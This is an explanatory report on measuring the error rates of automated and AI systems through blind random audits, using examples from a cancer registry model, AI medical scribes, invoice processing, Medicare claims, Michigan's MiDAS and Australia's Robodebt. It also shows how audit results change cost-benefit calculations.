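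At the registry's usual volume of 89,000 reportable reports a year, the model would have wrongly rejected about 1,800 at the accuracy measured in the test, but about 13,000 at the accuracy measured in the audit. Some patients have several reports, so the number of missing tumours would have been lower, but the consequences would still have been serious because the registry's figures support cancer research and hospital planning. Experts would have had a good chance of noticing the problem from the first monthly part of the audit alone, since they would have found about twelve mistakes among roughly 80 reportable reports when they expected one or two.

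#### The causes and the second audit

One cause was the surplus of rare non-reportable tumours in the original 40,000 reports, which the researchers had used for both training and testing. The other cause was the model's design. It extracted features from each report, then used a second program to classify the report, with a cut-off chosen to perform well on some of those same 40,000 reports. That cut-off did not work on the reports that arrived every day.

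The registry drew a new training set of 40,000 reports at random and replaced the model with two simpler ones. The system accepts a report if either model classifies it as reportable, which reduces the number of missed tumours but lets in more non-reportable ones. In a test on 30,400 randomly selected reports from three years, the new system correctly classified 98% of reportable and 92% of non-reportable tumours.

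Gondara and colleagues report that a second audit found similar accuracy in daily use, within two points of the experts'. They give no counts or intervals, so this is hard to check. Accuracy on non-reportable tumours was 92%, six points below the 98% they expected from experts, so the claim of equivalence can only apply to reportable tumours. Still, the second test predicted performance far better than the first, probably because its reports were a random sample of those the registry receives.

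Neither audit could detect tumours that eMaRC had missed, because neither sampled the reports that eMaRC had rejected. If eMaRC recognised 95% of reportable tumours and the new models recognised 98% of those, the registry's overall recall would be about 93%. The 95% is only an example, and the registry would have to sample the rejected reports to find the real figure.

This sampling frame also slightly weakens the blinding, because an expert who knew how the registry drew the sample would know that eMaRC had classified every report in it as reportable. The expert would still not know the language model's classifications, which the audit was testing.

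### AI notes for doctors

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note for the medical record, which the doctor is supposed to check before signing. Errors in these notes are harder to measure than errors in invoices or pathology reports, because the notes have to be checked against the conversation, and often nobody kept a recording.

The closest thing to an audit of notes in use comes from the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues, in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked the doctors to rate some of their own drafts for errors and to say how dangerous each error would be if nobody corrected it. The doctors rated 356 drafts:

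| Problem | Share of rated drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Invented something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something by accident | 9.3% |
| Contained possible bias against a group of patients | 1.1% |
| Any error with a potentially serious or imminent risk of harm | 5.3% |

The most serious errors included wrongly stating that a patient had diabetes and leaving out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. If the 5.3% rate held across all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would contain a potentially dangerous error.

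That calculation assumes the rated drafts were typical, and they may not have been. The doctors had volunteered to try the scribe. The researchers asked each doctor to rate 20 drafts, but the median doctor rated 11, so doctors could have skipped the longest or most troublesome ones. A random sample of 356 drafts would have an interval from about 3.4% to 8.2%, but that doesn't account for this kind of selection.

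The doctors also weren't blind, since they rated each draft while reading it. They had been in the room, which gave them an advantage over an outside reviewer, but they usually rated a draft several hours after the visit, and a fluent draft can easily shape someone's memory of a conversation. Omissions are particularly hard to notice because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the page. The true share of drafts with omissions could therefore be higher than 18%.

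Even an accurate error rate for drafts would not be the error rate in medical records, because doctors correct some of the errors. Doctors changed nothing in 15% of the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data. Some of those notes may have been perfect, but doctors may not have read others. Telling which were which would require comparing the signed notes with what was said.

#### A blind comparison of simulated visits

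UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that used blind raters. The researchers recorded five simulated primary care visits. HealthDay (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 people produced notes, and that 30 raters took part. According to NEJM Clinician, six raters scored each note for accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and other qualities without knowing who or what had written it. The AI notes scored lower in all five cases, by up to 23 points on a 50-point scale according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

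This is good evidence that the scribes wrote worse notes than people did from the same recordings. The quality scores don't give an error rate, because they also reflect how well organised and useful a note is. A note could lose many points without containing a false statement, or score well despite one dangerous mistake.

Five visits are also a very small sample, however many tools and raters take part, because all the notes on one visit share its difficulties. Two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks. These are realistic problems, but the researchers chose them, so the average score across the five visits doesn't show how the scribes perform in an ordinary week. In a clinic, a doctor should also correct the AI notes, but no doctor did so in this study.

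#### The Ontario report

In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, criticised how the province had chosen AI scribes for its doctors. The province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had tested them on two simulated conversations. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 approved vendors had some problem with accuracy. Nine fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

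The last figure, 85%, is the share of vendors that made the mistake at least once, not the share of notes that contained it. If every vendor produced two notes, between 17 and 34 of the 40 notes (43% to 85%) missed such details. That range applies only to the two test conversations and gives every vendor equal weight, regardless of how many doctors use its product.

The test is more useful as evidence about the purchasing process. Supply Ontario knew about the errors and approved the vendors anyway. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario could count for up to 30%. A vendor could therefore have scored 96% without earning any points for accuracy.

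Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors still make the final decisions about treatment (CP24, 2026). But the auditor had found that the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note, and she recommended making this mandatory. Confirmation would at least remind doctors to look, but it wouldn't show that they had read the note carefully, or that a careful reading would have caught a missing detail.

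Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, made the stronger objection that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). AI has improved quickly, so the current versions may well make fewer of these mistakes. But neither the tests nor their age can show how much better the current versions are.

Of the three evaluations, only the one at UC Davis gives an error rate for notes from real visits. That rate is rough, covers one scribe's drafts in 2024, and comes from doctors who volunteered and knew what they were judging. None of the three measures how many errors remain after doctors sign the notes.

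A hospital could measure this by recording randomly selected visits with the patients' consent. A clinician would listen to each recording and list the facts that belong in the record, without seeing the AI's note. Someone would then compare that list with the draft note and the signed version. At UC Davis's volume, about 730 visits would be enough to measure a 5% rate of dangerous errors to within 1.5 percentage points. The hospital would also have to report how many patients refused, because the audit would not cover their visits.

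## Recalculating whether the system is worth keeping

Before the invoice company knew about the errors in passed invoices, it calculated how much its system saves. Staff used to handle every invoice by hand at $4 each, so the 114,000 passed invoices would have cost $456,000. The system costs $72,000 a year, which leaves an apparent saving of $384,000. The comparison excludes the 6,000 flagged invoices because staff handle them with or without the system.

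The apparent saving treats a passed invoice as if it were as good as one that a person had processed. With an audit result, the company can correct for the difference:

saving = manual cost avoided − system cost − audit cost − *c* × (*S* − *H*)

*S* is the number of undetected errors the system makes in a year, *H* is the number staff would have made on the same invoices, and *c* is the average cost of an error. The formula subtracts *H* because the company would have paid for those errors if it had not used the system.

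The audit put *S* at about 3,420. It cost $9,000, for 1,800 readings at $5 each. Suppose people get 1% of these invoices wrong, so that *H* is 1,140. The saving is then

456,000 − 72,000 − 9,000 − *c* × (3,420 − 1,140) = 375,000 − 2,280*c*

The net saving reaches zero when *c* is 375,000/2,280, or about $164. This is the break-even cost per error. If undetected errors cost more than this on average, the system loses money. The company may struggle to say exactly what an error costs, but it only has to decide whether the average is above or below $164.

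Suppose the accounts department estimates the average cost of an error at $120, including staff time, late fees and unrecovered overpayments. The 2,280 extra errors then cost $273,600, and the saving falls to $101,400, about a quarter of the apparent figure. The cost of the audit accounts for little of that fall. Correcting the 45 errors the audit found could also avoid up to $5,400 in losses, which the formula leaves out.

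A manager who relied on the dashboard would be even further off. It shows no errors among passed invoices, so the system would appear to prevent all 1,140 human errors, and the saving would come to $520,800 before any audit.

### How the audit's uncertainty affects the saving

The ends of the audit's 95% confidence interval give very different savings:

| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
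| Error rate among passed invoices | 2.25% | 3% | 3.99% |
| Errors beyond those people would make | 1,425 | 2,280 | 3,409 |
| Saving at $120 per error | $204,000 | $101,400 | −$34,000 |
| Break-even cost per error | $263 | $164 | $110 |

Throughout this range, the system would save money if the average error cost less than $110 and lose money if it cost more than $263. At the company's figure of $120, it could do either, depending on where in the range the true value lies.

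At $120 per error, the system loses money if more than 3.74% of passed invoices are wrong. If that were the true rate, only about 7% of samples of 1,500 would contain 45 errors or fewer. So a loss is unlikely, but the 95% interval doesn't rule it out. The company would have to read about 2,200 passed invoices in total to rule it out by the simple margin formula, or nearly 2,900 by the Wilson interval, assuming the error rate in the sample stays at 3%. Both figures allow for the $3,500 to $7,000 cost of the extra readings.

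That is cheap for a decision worth about $100,000 a year, but more precision is worth paying for only if it could change what the company does. The company has already learned from the audit where the errors are, which is more valuable.

### Deming's rule and the options

The company could keep the system as it is, withdraw it, or have staff check some or all of the invoices it passes. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked on quality in manufacturing, considered a similar choice for factories that receive parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his "all-or-none rule", by which inspecting either every part or none is cheapest under certain conditions.

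Let *k*₁ be the cost of checking one item, *k*₂ the cost of letting a wrong one through, and *p* the share of items that are wrong. Checking an item costs *k*₁, and skipping it costs *pk*₂ on average. If a factory inspects a fraction *f* of the items, picked at random, its average cost per item is

*fk*₁ + (1 − *f*)*pk*₂

This is a straight line in *f*, so its lowest point is at one end. The factory should inspect everything if *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂ and nothing if it is smaller. Checking a random half is never the cheapest choice, because if the first check is worth its cost, so is the next.

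For the company, *k*₁/*k*₂ is 4/120, or 3.33%. Using this ratio as the threshold assumes that a check catches every error, but the company's staff leave 1% of invoices wrong. Checking therefore lowers the error rate by only *p* − 1%, which raises the threshold to 4.33%. The overall error rate of 3% is below that, so checking every passed invoice would cost more than it saved.

The answer changes if the company can tell risky invoices from safe ones, because it can then apply the rule to each group separately. In the higher-risk group of 14,000 invoices, 15% are wrong, far above the threshold. In the other 100,000, only 1.32% are wrong. The company should therefore check all of the first group and none of the second:

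| Option | Cost of checking | Errors left | Saving compared with manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system as it is | $0 | 3,420 | $101,400 |
| Withdraw it | none (manual work instead) | 1,140 | $0 |
| Check all 114,000 | $456,000 | 1,140 | −$81,000 |
| Check the 14,000 higher-risk invoices | $56,000 | 1,460 | $280,600 |

Checking every invoice is worse than withdrawing the system, because the company pays for both the full manual process and the system. Even if showing staff the system's answers cut the cost of a check to $2, with 1.5% of invoices left wrong, the company would save $78,600, which is less than it would save by not checking at all.

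Checking the higher-risk group costs $56,000 and removes 1,960 errors, which would have cost $235,200. It also makes the decision much less sensitive to the cost of an error, because the break-even cost per error rises from $164 to about $997. A rough estimate of the group's error rate is enough to justify the checks. A simple random sample of 1,500 would include about 184 of these invoices and 28 errors, giving an interval of roughly 11% to 21%, all well above the threshold.

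The figure of 1% left wrong may be optimistic, because people in experiments often accepted wrong suggestions. If staff caught only half of the group's 2,100 errors, the saving would be $171,400. The checks would pay for themselves if staff caught more than 467 errors, or 22%.

The machine judge's list of 2,280 suspect invoices would be an even better place to start. Reading them would cost $9,120 and should remove nearly 1,800 errors, bringing the saving to about $304,000 before the cost of the judge. That estimate is less secure because it is based on a sample in which the judge marked 28 invoices and was right about 22.

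A blind audit estimates *p*, which the company needs before it can apply Deming's rule. The rule excludes partial inspection, but it applies to inspection meant to remove errors, so the company can still audit a sample to estimate *p*. The company could read less if *p* stayed far below the threshold year after year, but regular sampling would be more useful if *p* varied, because it would show when to start or stop checking.

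The company could also improve the system, as the British Columbia registry did when it rebuilt its model after the first audit. Halving the error rate to 1.5% would be worth about $205,000 a year if nobody checked the passed invoices. If staff already checked the higher-risk group, halving the error rate in the rest would be worth only about $79,000.

### The errors people would have made

The 1% rate for people has as much influence on the result as the system's rate, and so far the company has only assumed it:

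| Human error rate | Extra errors from the system | Break-even cost per error | Saving at $120 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,850 | $132 | $33,000 |
| 1% | 2,280 | $164 | $101,400 |
| 2% | 1,140 | $329 | $238,200 |
| 3% | 0 | none | $375,000 |

At 3%, the system would make no more errors than people, so the cost of an error wouldn't affect the decision. If people made more errors than the system, the difference would count in its favour. Something similar happened in the data-extraction study by Gartlehner and colleagues, although a person had checked the AI's work.

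The company can't get the human error rate from its old records, for the same reason it can't get the system's from the dashboard, so it needs a separate blind audit of the human work.

The company could run this audit on invoices that clerks processed before it bought the system. This assumes that invoices haven't become harder or easier since. Alternatively, it could have clerks process, as part of their ordinary work, the 1,500 passed invoices that auditors have already read. The reference judgments already exist, so this would cost only $6,000 in handling. The clerks shouldn't know which invoices are part of the test, because they would probably take more care with them than usual.

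Using invoices the system passed also makes the comparison fair. The clerks' error rate across all invoices would include mistakes on the blurred scans that the system sends to staff anyway, so it would overstate their error rate on the work the system has taken over.

A second sample adds its own sampling error. If auditors found 15 errors in a separate sample of 1,500 invoices processed by clerks, the margin of error on the company's saving would rise from about $118,000 to about $137,000. Having the clerks and the system process the same invoices could reduce this margin, provided that some of the invoices are difficult for both.

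### Errors that cost more than others

An average cost of $120 per error can come from errors with very different costs. Suppose 98% of the system's errors cost $20 each to correct, and the other 2% cost $5,000 each because the money has gone to a fraudster or to a supplier that has closed. The average is about $120, but the $5,000 errors account for 84% of the total cost.

The company would probably estimate the average from the 45 errors in its sample, which should contain about one severe error. By chance it could easily contain none or two:

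| Severe errors among the 45 | Chance | Estimated average cost | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $20 | $329,400 |
| 1 | 37% | $131 | $77,100 |
| 2 | 17% | $241 | −$175,200 |
| 3 or more | 6% | $352 or more | −$427,600 or worse |

Only one of these outcomes is close to the true saving of about $102,000. The estimated error rate is the same in all of them, so an audit can estimate how often errors occur reasonably well and still estimate their cost poorly.

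It would help to read more of the invoices where an error would be expensive, such as those that are for large amounts or change a supplier's bank account. Deming's rule may even justify checking all of them. If an error on such an invoice would cost $5,000, the ratio *k*₁/*k*₂ is 0.08%, so a careful check is worthwhile even where the system is nearly always right, as long as the checkers don't introduce errors.

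The formula also uses the same cost for an error whether a person or the system makes it. The system's errors may cost more, since a clerk might notice that an invoice for stationery can't be for $90,000. If human errors cost only $60 on average and the system's cost $120, the saving would fall from $101,400 to $33,000.

Some of the harm falls on people outside the company. An underpaid supplier has to chase the missing money and may pay interest on a loan in the meantime. If each error cost suppliers $60 on top of the company's $120, the 2,280 extra errors would cost them $136,800. The company would still be $101,400 better off, but the company and its suppliers together would be $35,400 worse off. A company that counts only its own costs will keep some systems that do more harm than good. Outsiders can bear far more of the harm when a government makes the errors.

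### Medicare's sample of claims

Medicare is the U.S. health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In its fee-for-service part, the government pays doctors, hospitals and suppliers for each service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, estimates each year how much of this money it paid improperly. According to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, the CERT programme reviews a stratified random sample of claims to decide whether Medicare paid them properly under its coverage, coding and payment rules. CERT asks providers to send documents supporting each claim, normally within 45 days.

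The result is a share of money, not a share of claims:

improper payment rate = estimated dollars paid improperly / total dollars paid

The latest improper payment rate for fee-for-service Medicare, covering claims from July 2024 to June 2025, is 7.32%, or $33.96 billion, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). Those figures imply total payments of about $464 billion. The previous year's figures were 6.55% and $28.83 billion. Higher total spending accounts for roughly $1.6 billion of the increase of about $5.1 billion, and the higher rate accounts for the rest.

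CMS's breakdown for the previous year shows why ranking categories by rate or by total can lead to different priorities. Medical equipment and supplies had an improper payment rate of 24.12%, totaling $2.27 billion. Hospital inpatient payments had a rate of 3.15%, totaling $4.61 billion. Extra checks would find nearly eight times as much improper payment per dollar of equipment claims as per dollar of inpatient claims, but most improper payments are outside the equipment category.

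The total can't be used directly as money lost in a cost formula, because CMS (2026) counts overpayments, underpayments and payments for which it had too little information to tell whether they were proper. An underpayment adds to the figure even though Medicare spent less than it should have. A missing document adds to it even if the patient needed the treatment and received it. Counting payments with missing documents is like counting every illegible invoice in the invoice audit as wrong, which gives the top of the possible range. CMS also stresses that the figure doesn't measure fraud.

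CERT's sample is random, but CMS doesn't describe its reviewers as blind. They have to decide whether Medicare paid a claim properly, so they probably know what it paid. CERT also has no counterpart to *H*, because it doesn't estimate how many errors a different way of processing claims would have produced. It can therefore show whether improper payments are rising, but not whether Medicare's current system is better than an alternative.

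Recent claims about savings from AI leave out more of the calculation. ExecutiveGov's *Messick*, an article about a CMS official of that name, reports that the agency's anti-fraud centre put its savings at $42 billion a year. Another official had earlier credited AI with saving $2 billion since March 2025 through better fraud detection and contract oversight. Both figures appear to be gross. To get a net figure, CMS would have to subtract the cost of the tools and investigations, and the harm to honest providers whose payments it suspended by mistake. CMS analysts make the final decisions on payments, which should prevent some of those mistakes, but finding out how many remain would require checking the decisions.

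The latest CERT rate can't show whether the new tools work, because most of the claims it covers predate them. CMS expects its recent measures to affect the 2027 rate, but a lower rate could also have other causes, such as better paperwork from providers.

Measuring the errors costs very little compared with the payments. ExecutiveGov reports that CMS awarded the contractor Serco $109 million to support CERT. Even if that covered only one year, it would be about 0.02% of what Medicare paid out.

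### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which was built to collect unemployment taxes and pay unemployment benefits. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists more accurate data and lower operating costs among the new system's goals. MiDAS also decided whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it made 53,633 findings of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. These findings resemble the company's passed invoices because the system reached them without a person checking.

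Later reviews overturned a large share of the findings, but the share depended on which cases they covered:

| Cases | Share overturned |
|---|---|
| Findings that people appealed | 92% |
| Part of the 53,633 automated findings | 93% |
| Findings from 2013–2015 reviewed in early 2017 | 47.5% |
| More than 62,000 penalties that nobody appealed | about 70% |

None of these figures comes from a blind audit of a random sample. The 92% is based on appeals. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that only 8% of them upheld the fraud finding. People who knew they were innocent were presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all findings may well be lower. The 47.5% comes from a partly finished review of about 28,000 cases, described in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance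 fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

The largest review, described in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), reversed about 44,000 penalties. It avoided the bias in appeals by looking only at people who hadn't appealed, but they are a selected group too. The agency was also reviewing its own findings, so its staff knew that each case had first been judged fraud. That could have led them to uphold wrong findings, while public criticism of the system could have led them to reverse correct ones.

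The differences between the reviews affect how many people the state owes compensation. They matter much less for deciding whether to keep the system, because even by the lowest figure, nearly half of the accusations reviewed were false.

A random sample of 30 findings would have been enough to detect a problem this large. If 70% of findings were wrong, the sample would contain about 21 wrong ones, giving a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 83% for the error rate. The state could have known within the first weeks that most of its fraud findings were probably false.

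Waiting for appeals took far longer. Open Minds reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to properly notify accused people in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time. The system that made the errors therefore also prevented appeals that would have revealed them.

Michigan agreed to refund $20.8 million, an average of about $470 per reversed case, though some people may not have paid. A refund doesn't compensate people for the months they went without the money or for living under a fraud accusation. Any savings the state had attributed to these penalties came partly from people who owed nothing.

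### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, sent people demands to repay welfare benefits. In many cases it spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then received benefits for six months with no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those on benefits, so the person appears to have hidden their earnings and been overpaid. The calculation is wrong for anyone whose income varied like this, even if the tax record is accurate.

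Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against about 526,000 people, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. If the government had measured success by the debts it raised, it would have counted nearly all of that as a gain. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for government services, said the government later refunded or cancelled about A$1.7 billion.

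A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, worked out the scheme's net effect on the government's budget. Albanese read its figures aloud at the press conference:

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Estimated savings | 406.2 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971.4 |
| Net cost | 565.2 |

The inquiry found that the scheme, which was meant to save money, had cost more than twice what it saved. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Adding this to the inquiry's figure brings the net cost to about A$1.04 billion.

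The compensation pays for harm that people had already suffered but that the government's accounts had until then left out. The Commission did not try to put a figure on the scheme's wider costs to society, though it called them real. It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. An average cost per error describes such harm poorly, and a government that used one could make the scheme look acceptable by choosing a low enough number.

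The Commission investigated the scheme's legality, the decisions behind it and its financial result. Its accounts aren't a blind audit either, which would have estimated what share of the debts were wrong. Auditors could have made that estimate by drawing debts at random and recalculating each one from fortnightly payslips, without seeing the amount the scheme had demanded. This would have exposed the averaging errors early, but even a low error rate wouldn't have made the scheme lawful.

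Two recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make future savings claims easier to test. The first is that the departments document the assumptions and data behind the savings they expect from such compliance measures, and give this material to the finance department to examine. The second is that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. That body could measure the error rate a department had assumed and recalculate the savings before the department sent out hundreds of thousands of demands.
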